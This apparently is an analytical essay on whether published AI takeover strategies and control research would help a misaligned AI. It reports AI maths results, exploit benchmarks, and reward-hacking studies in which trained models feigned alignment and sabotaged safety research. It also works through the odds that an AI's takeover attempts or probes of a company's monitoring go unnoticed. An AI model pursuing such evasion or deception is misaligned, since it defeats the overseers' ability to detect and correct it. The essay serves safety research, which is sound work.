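In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results from Astra that each resolved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. Experts told *Scientific American*, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that two of the most exciting results relied on recent work without properly citing it. A proof about packing balls in spaces of many dimensions depended on an argument from a 2016 paper. A result in group theory combined ideas from two papers (2016 and 2019), and a co-author of the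 2019 paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The magazine attributed the success to superhuman patience in fitting pieces together, not to a great intellectual leap.

The September scores were soon out of date. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about one family for every eleven problems. Most results came from a single fixed procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so people were not steering each one by hand.

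OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. About a third of the results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and those are the safest to rely on. But the release was significant even on a cautious reading. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the running record for its benchmark, shows that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release.

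The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software and library the proof relies on, certified it a day later. OpenAI's October release had included a weaker "quasi-Riemann" result. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), said he had never expected to see even that result in his lifetime, and called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". It is hard to describe the proof as just a patient assembly of known ideas, although nobody yet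 understands it well enough to say how much of it is new.

Outsiders often can't tell whose ideas an AI's result contains, even when the result is correct. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

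### How far mathematics bears on strategy

Supporters of the "devise it anyway" argument could cite AI's results in 2026 as strong evidence. Systems that nobody would call generally superintelligent are solving problems that defeated specialists for decades, so, on this view, they could surely devise a takeover strategy that took an essayist far less work.

However, proving theorems is more like Go than StarCraft. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each proof, so a system can try thousands of flawed arguments without harm and keep the one that passes. No software can check a plan for taking over a country, and a plan that looks sound at every step can fail because one official doesn't believe a forged message. The planner finds out late and usually can't try again. We should therefore expect AI systems to become inventive in mathematics some time before they become equally inventive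 in strategy.

Some parts of a takeover give quick feedback. An attacker can soon tell whether a break-in to a computer system has worked, and can rehearse it on a copy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using plans that nobody had given them. For such steps, a near-human-level system may well reach the devising threshold before it has everything it needs to carry out a whole takeover. Steps that depend on how people will react, or on doing many things in the right order over months, are better candidates for the window.

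Mathematicians also choose the problems that the AI works on. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them, and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. An AI seeking power already has its overall goal, but it must still find the intermediate goals, and a published strategy is largely a list of those.

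Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) describes work on the Riemann hypothesis in which Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he admits he doesn't yet fully follow. So Claude did work that Alpöge could not easily have done, within a direction he had chosen. If there is a window in which an AI can carry out an approach it couldn't invent, it would look like this in practice, with a system extremely capable of carrying an approach through once somebody has pointed it out. The example doesn't prove that the window exists, since Claude might have found the approach alone.

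The evidence about recombination favours the argument more clearly. Most published takeover strategies combine familiar elements, such as hacking, money, persuasion and secrecy, and a system with great patience for fitting known pieces together should be able to reassemble them. Reading more may not help much either. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, although in an earlier test on other conjectures such a library had made no difference to accuracy. (The models had probably learned much of that literature in training, and none of the papers contained the answers.)

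But recombination depends on somebody having published the pieces. Without the 2016 and 2019 papers, Astra would have had to invent their ideas before combining them, and perhaps it couldn't have. So withholding a new arrangement of well-known elements protects very little, but withholding an unusual element could protect more, because many different plans may lack only that element.

Cleverness may also help less in strategy than in mathematics. Grace asks how much "headroom" there is above human performance at various tasks, and describes a possible world in which smarter planners could manage only slightly more complicated schemes than humans can before uncertainty overwhelmed the planning. In that world the best plans are fairly simple, and a near-human-level system could probably find them. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in general, but says this isn't obvious.

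A recent mathematics experiment suggests a way to test the "devise it anyway" argument directly. In the First Proof project, described by Adamczewski and Bloom, mathematicians contributed problems they had already solved, with short proofs they had never published or posted online. In the second round, the organisers gave ten such problems to four AI systems, and thirty expert referees judged the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. Unlike open problems, these had solutions that people had already found, but the AI systems could not have read them, which is the situation the argument describes.

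People who keep their threat models private could run the same test on strategies, giving a model only the goal and the circumstances and letting it try many times. Judges would then check whether any answer matched the private strategy or was at least as good. The test would have to stay private, because the best answers would be new strategies, and the judging would be subjective, as it was for the mathematicians. It would also have to be repeated with each new generation of models. A high rate of rediscovery would be much better evidence for premise 2 than anything in number theory. If the models kept missing the strategy but could follow it once shown, there would be a window between when models can carry it out and when they can invent it, and the people who devised it would have good reason to keep it private.

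## How much does reading a strategy save over finding it?

Suppose a near-human-level AI would eventually come up with every strategy it could carry out. Premise 2 would then be true, but premise 3, that finding a strategy takes the AI very little time or effort, might still be false.

### What a search costs on average

If each attempt takes effort *c* and works with probability *p*, finding something that works takes an average effort of *c*/*p*. To see why, let *N* be the average number of attempts. The AI always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and is back where it started. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. For example, if one attempt in a hundred works, the AI needs a hundred attempts on average.

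In an invented example, an AI has a 1% chance of success per attempt without the text and a 20% chance with it, and each attempt uses $1,000 of computing. The search then costs $100,000 on average without the text and $5,000 with it. Saving $95,000 would matter a great deal to a student but hardly at all to an AI that can freely use a company's data centre. If the search required nothing but money, premise 3 would be close to true for most of the systems people worry about.

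But some attempts also risk detection. An AI can try a plan in thought by imagining how people would respond, and drop the plan if it looks bad. Such attempts take little compute, many copies of the AI can make them at once, and a failure changes nothing outside the computer. When the AI tries a plan in the world, by sending the message or logging in to the machine, somebody may notice. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is 95% for five attempts (0.99 to the power 5) and only 37% for a hundred.

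An AI that stops as soon as an attempt works does a bit better than that, because it sometimes succeeds early. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working and a chance *q* of being noticed, the AI's chance of succeeding before anyone notices is roughly *p*/(*p* + *q*). With *q* at 1%, that is 95% when one attempt in five works and 50% when one in a hundred does. In this example, reading the text nearly doubles the AI's chance of succeeding unnoticed, even though the AI would have found the strategy without help.

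An AI can recover most of the difference by evaluating ideas before trying them. Suppose it can reject nine out of ten bad ideas this way and never rejects a good one. If one idea in a hundred is good, it keeps that one and about ten bad ones, so roughly one attempt in eleven works, and its chance of succeeding unnoticed rises from 50% to about 90%. How much a published strategy saves depends heavily on how well the AI can judge plans without trying them. Takeover plans can't be checked mechanically the way proofs can, and a near-human-level system might be about as bad as we are at predicting how officials or rivals will react.

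Developers can also read the written reasoning of many models, and a long search gives them more to read. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained models on tasks with a loophole and used another model to monitor their reasoning for signs that they were exploiting it. The monitor caught models that had to find the loophole themselves but missed those that got the answer from a hint. An AI that has read its plan may likewise leave less evidence in its reasoning than one that had to work the plan out.

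The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An AI that has failed fifty times may be missing one idea, in which case it will probably fail the next fifty times too.

### What happens when researchers withhold the description

Computer security is a convenient field for measuring how much a model gains from reading a strategy instead of finding it. Researchers can give a model a copy of faulty software, with or without a description of the flaw, and check automatically whether the model exploits it. Public descriptions of flaws are often short and leave out the steps for exploiting them, so a model that reads one still has to work out those steps.

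The most often quoted experiment is now old. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 fifteen real security flaws and five tries at each. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) with the public description and one (7%) without it. Eleven of the flaws were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain much of the success. The other nine models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none even with the description. For most of these flaws, then, GPT-4 could carry out the attack once told about it but couldn't find it in five tries.

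GPT-4 took about 21 actions per flaw without the description and 24 with it, so it didn't make up for the missing text by searching longer. Without the description, it tended to settle on one kind of weakness and try variations on it, without going back to consider others. It identified the right weakness in five of the 15 cases but could exploit only one of them, so the description evidently gave it more than the name of the problem.

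Fang and colleagues also give a worked example of *c*/*p*. A run cost $3.52 on average and 40% of runs with the description succeeded, so each successful exploit cost $8.80, against their estimate of $25 for a human expert. They don't do this calculation for runs without the description, but we can bound the result. Seventy-five such runs at the same price would cost $264, and between one and five of them succeeded, because GPT-4 exploited only one flaw and had up to five tries at it. Each success therefore cost between $53 and $264, or six to thirty times as much as with the description. Even $264 is only about five hours of the expert's pay. The average is misleading, though, because GPT-4 failed on the other fourteen flaws, and nobody knows what a successful search would have cost for those.

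Later tests used more flaws and found smaller differences. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann et al., 2025) tested three agent programs built on GPT-4o on 40 critical flaws in web applications. The results section reports success rates over five tries of up to 13% without a description of the flaw and 25% with one. The introduction, however, gives 13% as the best rate with the description, so these numbers need some caution. One of the three agents did better without the description, and its logs show that it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. This fits the earlier point that a capable AI would probably use something other than the published strategy, and it suggests that reading a strategy can hurt a system's performance by fixing its attention on a worse plan.

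In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects and varied how much they told the model about each one. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws when it had only the code, and about 9% when it also had a description, typically 24 words long. Adding the location of the failure, and then the developers' fix, helped considerably more. Of the 142 flaws published after its training data ended, it reproduced five without the description and eight with it, a much smaller difference, though on few cases. The paper also cites estimates that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, while automated tools that bombard programs with inputs take a median of 324 days to expose one. Those tools run unattended and cheaply, so the comparison is rough, but it gives an idea of how much longer it can take to find a flaw than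 to reproduce a known one.

### How far more attempts can replace the text

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 110 flaws in real web applications and on eight simulated company networks. GPT-5.5 did best. On the web applications, it succeeded 16.1% of the time when it knew only the address and 33.0% when it had more concrete hints. On the networks, the hints raised its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%.

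These are averages over three tries. If a task counts as solved when any of the three tries worked, GPT-5.5 without hints reached 28.2% on the web applications and 43.9% on the networks, nearly as good as an average single try with hints. On this evidence, the hints helped about as much as two extra attempts. That saving is small if an attacker can retry without risk, but in a real network each extra attempt would have given the defenders another chance to notice. In these tests, the systems repeatedly set off decoys that the researchers had planted to catch intruders, and left warnings in the logs.

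Extra attempts don't always help, however. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four openly available models on an updated version of the CVE-Bench flaws, with up to sixteen tries each. The table gives the percentage of the 40 flaws that each model exploited. The last column is for a version of the agent that studied its failures and rewrote its own instructions and tools between tries.

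| Model | 1 try, no description | 16 tries, no description | 1 try, with description | 16 tries, with description | 16 tries, no description, learning from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 16.9 | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 26.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 27.5 | 32.5 |

Without the description, DeepSeek-V3.1 exploited 15% of the flaws in sixteen tries. If it had had a 13% chance on each flaw every time, it would have exploited about 89%. Instead, it exploited the same six flaws on most tries and failed all sixteen tries on the other thirty-four. The average chance per attempt is therefore a poor guide to how long a search will take. For three of the four models, a single try with the description exploited more flaws than sixteen tries without it.

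With the description, each model exploited at least five flaws (seven for Kimi-K2.5) that it failed to exploit in sixteen tries without it. At least for a search of that length, the models needed the description to exploit those flaws. They might have found some of them on their own in a thousand tries.

The last column gives more support to the "devise it anyway" argument. Without any description, agents that learned from their failures did about as well as ordinary agents that had the description and the same number of tries. They used extra computing to analyse what went wrong, but an AI can easily do more thinking. An AI with a good way of learning from failure may not need the text much, but it does need to fail first. In the experiment, the agents failed on a test copy. An AI that couldn't rehearse its plan would have to make its failed attempts where the people it was trying to outwit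 could see them.

The public description of a software flaw reports something that somebody has confirmed, so a model that has read it knows the flaw exists. By contrast, hardly anyone has tested a published takeover strategy. An AI that reads one doesn't have to come up with the idea, but it still has to find out whether the strategy works, which is most of the work for many plans. These experiments therefore probably overstate how much search a takeover story would save. They are closer to the case of a careful threat model whose writer has checked each step.

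### Whether better models need the text less

| Test | Model | Without description | With description | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 15 flaws, five tries | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% | 13 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 40 flaws, five tries | GPT-4o | 13% | 25% | 1.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1,507 flaws, one try | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | about 9% | 2.7 |
| Fan and colleagues, 40 flaws, one try | Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3% | 26.1% | 1.4 |
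| Liu and colleagues, web applications, average try | GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, company networks, average try | GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 46.3% | 1.5 |

The table is too weak to show whether the gap closes as models improve. Most of the fall in the ratio comes from the first row, and that test had only fifteen flaws. The tests also count success differently. CyberGym counts only the particular flaw that the researchers had in mind, whereas CVE-Bench accepts any way in, which makes searching without the description look easier. The amount of help also varies, from a sentence or two to a list of specific weaknesses.

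Comparisons within a single test are safer, and they don't show the gap closing. Of the four models that Fan and colleagues tried, Kimi-K2.5 was the strongest and also gained the most from the description, 17.5 percentage points over sixteen tries against 12.5 for each of the others. A description helps only models that can use it but can't yet manage without it, so its benefit has to rise from zero and fall back to zero as models improve. The models in these tests were still in the middle. GPT-5.5, the strongest tested, failed on two thirds of the web flaws even with hints, and newer models have since overtaken it. Repeating the same tests on those newer models could settle fairly quickly whether they are past the peak.

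### When the search happens during training

An AI can also find a strategy during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Sometimes the model earns the score in a way its developers didn't intend, such as by passing the tests on a programming problem without solving it. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a small-scale version of the problem here, because a hack is a strategy that the model can either read about or stumble on, and researchers can watch which happens.

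Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model tries. Suppose the model tries a particular hack by chance once in 10,000 attempts, and a training run includes 1,000 attempts at tasks where the hack would work. The chance that the hack appears even once is then only about 10%. If a hint makes the model try it once in 100 attempts, the hack is practically certain to appear, and training then strengthens it.

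In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of how learning to hack affects models. According to Jose and Stastny (2026), who independently repeated part of the study in *Shallow Beliefs*, the researchers told the models about the hacks through hints in the instructions. The models then trained on programming tasks where those hacks worked. Those that learned to hack went on to misbehave more broadly, including by pretending to be aligned and sabotaging safety research.

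Researchers who want to study the effects of hacking have a good practical reason to tell models the hack, since an expensive training run might otherwise end before any model found it. The usefulness of these hints suggests that finding a hack takes real effort. But a study in which every model is given the hack can't measure how long the models would have taken to find it themselves. So the Anthropic study isn't evidence that models devise such strategies unaided, or that they can't.

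The replication shows more about the effect of reading. Jose and Stastny gave copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 model 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions would fail. All the copies had hints about the hacks in their instructions. Some had also trained on about 56,000 invented documents, roughly 200 million tokens, that discussed reward hacking and presented it as acceptable. The copies trained on the documents learned to hack sooner and more reliably, nearly always within 10 to 15 training steps. By the end, the runs that had learned to hack did so almost every time, with or without the documents. Jose and Stastny point out that the documents supplied both knowledge of the hacks and a favourable attitude to them. The experiment can't separate the two, so greater willingness to hack may explain as much of the gain in speed as easier search does.

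The training runs in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* isolate the effect of searching better, because they differed only in how hard the loophole was to find. When a hint gave the loophole away directly, the model earned nearly the maximum score within a few training steps. Models needed progressively more training when the hint took one, two or three steps of reasoning to work out. All the models ended up with about the same score.

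In that setting, reading only saved time. That matters if developers would have used the time to repair the task. Developers watching a training run can spot a hack while it is still rare, but they have less chance to do so if the model learns it in three steps rather than thirty. They may not keep up in either case. *SimHack* (2026) cites a report from Anthropic that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. It also describes how reinforcement learning can discover a very rare hack and quickly make it common.

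This is probably the strongest evidence for premise 3. A model doesn't need to find the hack often, because training turns a single lucky success into a habit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a model's earlier training could also seed severe hacking during reinforcement learning, even in otherwise weak models. But this kind of search relies on thousands of scored attempts, and an AI planning to seize power could practise that way only on parts of its plan.

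### Whether somebody else would have found it

Security researchers have long argued about whether a government agency that discovers a software flaw should tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep it secret and use it. Secrecy is easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw, so the argument depends on how often two parties discover a flaw independently. The "devise it anyway" argument has the same structure, with the people who wrote the strategy as the first party and the AI as the second.

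Two studies from 2017 tried to estimate how often a software flaw found by one party is also found by another. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public bug records for widely used software. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, at the RAND Corporation, used a private stock of working exploits and found a considerably lower rate. The difference is probably partly because public records are full of flaws in popular programs that many people were examining with similar tools, sometimes for a cash reward, while a private stock contains flaws its owners thought worth keeping, and flaws that others easily find don't stay useful for long. The private data can also miss rediscoveries by rivals who keep quiet, because the owner of a secret flaw usually learns that somebody else has found it only when it becomes public.

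Published strategies vary in the same way. Some are like the flaws in public records, while one that a specialist noticed after years in an obscure subject is more like an exploit in a private stock. A single average rediscovery rate for "takeover strategies" would therefore be of little use.

There is also a small amount of direct evidence on AI systems. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 software projects, without descriptions, for flaws that nobody had reported. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22. GPT-5 found 4 of GPT-4.1's 7 flaws, or 57%, but those 4 were only 18% of GPT-5's total. The rate therefore depends a lot on which system is stronger. This fits the argument, since a more capable searcher should find most of what a less capable one found. But GPT-5 still missed three of the seven, and if a strong version of premise 2 were true, it would have missed none.

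With only seven flaws, finding one more or one fewer would change the percentage a lot. Each model also searched for a limited time, so GPT-5 might have found the other three if it had kept going. The overlap could also be higher than it would be between unrelated models, because these two come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same text. On the other hand, models often differ more than one would expect. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of flaws and ran it inside four agent programs with different tools and instructions. Each program solved a similar share, but the four together solved nearly twice as many as the best one alone. An AI that failed to devise a strategy in one set-up might therefore devise it in another, so testing premise 2 with a single set-up would probably underestimate what the model can find.

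## What could a capable AI not work out for itself?

In the experiments with software flaws, even a model that got no description of the flaw could see the faulty program, so a good enough model could have found every flaw by studying the code. An AI planning a takeover would also need to know things it couldn't work out by study, such as who reads the security alerts at a particular company on a Sunday night.

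### Ideas and facts

The examples in the book FAQ, such as the idea that resources are useful, are general enough that an AI can work them out from what almost any large body of text would teach it about people. It can also work out that people who distrust it may test it, and that threatening them before it could win would be foolish. Leaving such ideas unwritten therefore protects hardly anyone.

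A particular fact is different because it could easily have been otherwise. A developer could have chosen other safeguards, or checked daily the records it now checks once a month. Suppose a company could have bought any of 16 monitoring systems, and an AI works out that 12 of them are too expensive or wouldn't run on the company's computers. The AI has one chance in four of guessing which of the rest the company bought. If the company chose among those four more or less arbitrarily, a vastly more intelligent AI would do no better.

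By 1940, for example, physicists on both sides of the Second World War knew that a nuclear reactor needed a material to slow down neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and that graphite was an obvious candidate. Whether it would work depended on how many neutrons pure graphite absorbs, which somebody had to measure. Enrico Fermi's group in New York measured it and, at Leo Szilard's urging, did not publish the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured a sample that was probably impure and got a discouraging figure, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. But the Germans had already thought of graphite, so secrecy could have held them back only by withholding the measurement.

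For strategies that depend on facts like this, premise 2 (that any AI able to carry out a strategy would have come up with it unaided) can fail even when the AI is a superintelligence. The earlier argument for premise 2 relied on efficiency, meaning that a sufficiently capable agent always chooses at least as well as you would. But the agent may not do so if you know something it doesn't, just as a burglar who has the combination to a safe can do better than a much cleverer burglar who doesn't.

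A more capable AI may not need to know which of the four monitoring systems it faces, though. It could look for a plan that works against all of them, and the more capable it is, the more likely it is to find one. Poker players can't deduce each other's cards, but in 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands by playing in a way that was hard to exploit whatever they held. Libratus still lost many individual hands, and seeing an opponent's cards would have helped in any of them. An AI attempting a takeover may get only one attempt, so knowing which system it faces could still help it.

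An AI can also gather information by reading a company's internal documents, searching the web, or doing something slightly odd to see whether anyone reacts. Like any action in the world, this carries some risk. Suppose a plan depends on six facts, and each check has a 5% chance of being noticed. The chance that at least one check is noticed is 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). If the AI can read four of the six facts in published documents, it has only two left to check, and the chance falls to 10%.

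Published takeover stories mostly contain ideas. Their companies are invented, so an AI learns nothing from them about the safeguards at a real company. A detailed account of the monitoring at a named developer may be much more useful to a misaligned AI than any story, even if it contains no takeover plan.

### Stenseke's case for silence

Stenseke worries about this more useful kind of writing, specifically research on how to control an AI that is smarter than people and may have goals that conflict with theirs. He first had this worry about ten years before publishing on it, but dismissed it as silly. When he returned to the idea, he noticed that hardly anyone had developed it, and it no longer seemed silly.

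His first argument, the argument from counter-productivity, is that work on control can undermine itself if a misaligned AI reads it. His second, the argument from suspicion, is that such work could make people look hostile to the AI, as someone who overheard the neighbours discussing how to restrain him would probably conclude about them.

Stenseke stated both arguments more strongly in a February 2025 seminar, *First rule of the AI control problem*, than in the published paper. In the seminar, he presented them as independently recommending that people worried about the problem not talk about it, and held that open work "will" make humanity appear threatening. In the paper, he wrote that it "may", and the two arguments count in favour of silence but could be outweighed by other considerations.

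This explains how he can defend both arguments and still be undecided. He rejects the objections he considers to the arguments, but objections to the policy of silence itself leave him unable to say whether anyone should adopt it. A good reason to keep quiet can be outweighed by better reasons to speak. For example, researchers who work in secret repeat each other's mistakes, and voters can't ask for rules about a danger that nobody mentions. Stenseke thinks the arguments probably extend to alignment research, though less directly, and he ends with recommendations on what people can safely discuss whether or not they adopt the policy.

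The "devise it anyway" argument is a natural reply to both of his arguments, but it works better against the one about suspicion. An AI that has been through months of testing, and knows that its developers can switch it off, can work out that people want to control it without reading any philosophy. It would be harder to work out how people would treat an AI that behaved well, because that depends on what those people are like. The public discussion contains some evidence about this, including arguments for treating AI systems decently, and ending the discussion would remove that evidence too.

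The reply only partly answers the counter-productivity objection. A superintelligent AI could presumably think of every control method that its developers thought of, so a general discussion of such methods would teach it little. But even a complete library of control research wouldn't reveal which methods a particular developer had adopted, or with what settings, as long as the developer had many published methods to choose from and didn't announce its choice. The objection is therefore a decent argument for discretion about what a developer has installed, but a rather poor one for never discussing the control problem.

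### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have had a similar argument for well over a century. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key stays secret. The key is a short piece of information that users can easily change. His reasons were practical, since thousands of soldiers have to use the system, some will be captured with their equipment, and an army can change a key in minutes but can't replace its ciphers overnight. The encryption methods that protect bank transfers today are public, and cryptographers trust them largely because many skilled people have tried and failed to break them.

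Yudkowsky and Soares apply much the same standard in the FAQ of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a plan for AI is bad if it works only when nobody on the internet criticises it, because somebody will always say what the developers would rather they didn't. This is a strong argument against a worldwide policy of silence, which one person with a blog could defeat. It also counts against any method of control that would fail as soon as the AI learned of it, since a superintelligent AI might guess the method.

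Kerckhoffs still wanted the key kept secret. An AI developer's equivalent of a key is a particular fact that it can easily change, such as which of the situations a model encounters this month are staged tests. A developer that followed his principle would let outsiders study the design of its safeguards, keep the current settings private and change them often, and avoid relying on secrets that would take years to replace.

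The comparison with ciphers also has a weakness that favours Stenseke's view. A good cipher stays secure against someone who knows everything except the key, and cryptographers can estimate how much computing it would take to break. Developers can't yet offer anything comparable for the safeguards around an advanced AI. Keeping the details of an imperfect safeguard private probably adds some protection, even if a better safeguard wouldn't need it. A plan that relies entirely on secrecy is bad, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, but it doesn't follow that publishing every detail of a plan that relies on secrecy a little is harmless.

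Secrecy also tends to keep out the wrong people. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The writer admits to having thought too simplistically about openness and now prefers a compromise. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people making the hard decisions. Outside scientists would do alignment research on the latest models and criticise the safety case, which is the developer's argument that a system is safe. Terrorists would not get the models. These critics need to know how a safeguard is designed, but seldom its current settings.

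### The proposal to remove alignment research from training data

In the early days of ChatGPT, a writer on alignment proposed that developers leave alignment and machine-learning research out of pretraining data, which would keep that knowledge from AI systems without asking anyone to stop writing. According to the writer, a misaligned system that was to behave well only until it was safe to stop would need to know that it was a model in training, how that training worked, how training differed from deployment, and what its overseers watched for. The writer thought that an AI almost certainly could not derive this knowledge from scratch, but that one with most of the internet to draw on might derive nearly all of it.

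In the crudest version, developers would delete the main alignment forums and the machine-learning section of the main scientific preprint archive. The writer guessed this would remove about 80% of the relevant material. A commenter thought deleting whole sites was too crude to do much good and suggested using a language model to filter out narrow topics instead, such as how researchers will test AIs for deception. The writer agreed that developers could target the filter much more precisely.

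The writer anticipated several objections to filtering. Some developers hope to use AI systems as alignment researchers, and those systems would need to know the field. The writer proposed training a model without the material, checking that it was safe, and only then teaching it alignment. Even these trusted models would not be given a second category of material, such as the exact test procedures. Filtering might make models less capable, but the forums are a tiny part of the data, and the writer was prepared to accept some loss. The writer answered the complaint that developers are running short of good text by saying that they already throw away large amounts for legal and commercial reasons.

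The objection closest to the "devise it anyway" argument was that the filter would miss things and a superintelligent AI could infer the rest. The writer conceded that this might be true, but thought that nobody knew it was, and that the filter was highly unlikely to make no difference. Since filtering had little downside and might help a lot, the writer considered it worth doing. This bet doesn't refute the objection, but it is sensible if the first dangerous systems are near human level. It is a poor bet if they are far beyond that.

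The writer's list also mixes ideas and facts. A model hardly needs research papers to learn that it is an AI in training, since developers commonly tell their models what they are and training tasks are recognizable from their instructions. The filter would do more to hide exact test procedures, which an AI can't deduce. The writer also suggested feeding models plausible but subtly wrong text about alignment. That could work for facts, but an AI can often see what is wrong with a bad idea by thinking about it.

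### How models inferred what nobody had told them

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recover information that their training text never states. Both models are now several generations old, so their successes are more informative than their failures.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They trained GPT-3.5 further on statements about the distance and direction between the coded cities and other places, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. No statement named the hidden city. All the reference places were at least 2,000 km away, because a very short distance would have revealed the city. The researchers also added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

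One such distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second place narrows this to at most two points, and a third distance usually decides between them. No single document contains the secret, so a censor searching for documents that contain it would find nothing to delete.

The researchers trained ten copies of the model, each on 5,045 statements per city. Afterwards the models could answer questions such as which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there, without being shown the statements again or writing out any reasoning. Their accuracy was consistently above a baseline that corrected for lucky guesses. Their estimates of distances to faraway places were off by 283 km on average. In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from the results of single flips, and described a mathematical function after seeing only its inputs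 and outputs.

The ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions. GPT-4 did better on every task where the researchers compared the two, which suggests that later models do better still. Treutlein and colleagues left open how far this kind of inference extends to more complicated secrets.

The results support the objection that a capable AI would infer whatever a filter left out, but only for facts that leave traces. The model already knew Paris, its location and its food, so it only had to learn which familiar place a label stood for. It also had thousands of hints per city, whereas a person with a globe would need about three accurate ones. If a developer's choice of safeguard left no traces in public text, an AI would have no hints to combine. In practice, developers leave traces in research papers, job advertisements, product documentation and conference talks.

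When researchers stop publishing on a topic, their silence can itself be a hint. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

Deleting harmful text from pretraining data may not prevent harmful behaviour. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model pretrained only on safe documents can still combine and generalise from them to produce unsafe behaviour. It proposes inserting short reflections on safety throughout the training text as well as filtering it.

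### What a filtered model lacks and what it can still use

The most thorough public test of filtering training data concerned biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, with and without text on topics that could help somebody make a biological weapon. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice exam on harmless knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Many of its questions are about experimental results that nobody could deduce by reasoning alone.

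They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 relevant documents, then flagged any training document containing at least two of those terms. For the main phase of training, they deleted every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. For a shorter final phase, they tried deleting every flagged document, 9.36% of the total, and also tried a milder version. In that version, a small second model checked whether each flagged document was about the topic, and they deleted only those that were, 4.96% of the total. The checking used less than 1% as much computing as training.

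The filtered models had little knowledge of the excluded biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities, though a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group several of them belong to, mentions slight losses in general knowledge with the strict filter. They then tried to teach the models the missing material through further training. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of biological text, or about 225 million words. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within several hundred steps.

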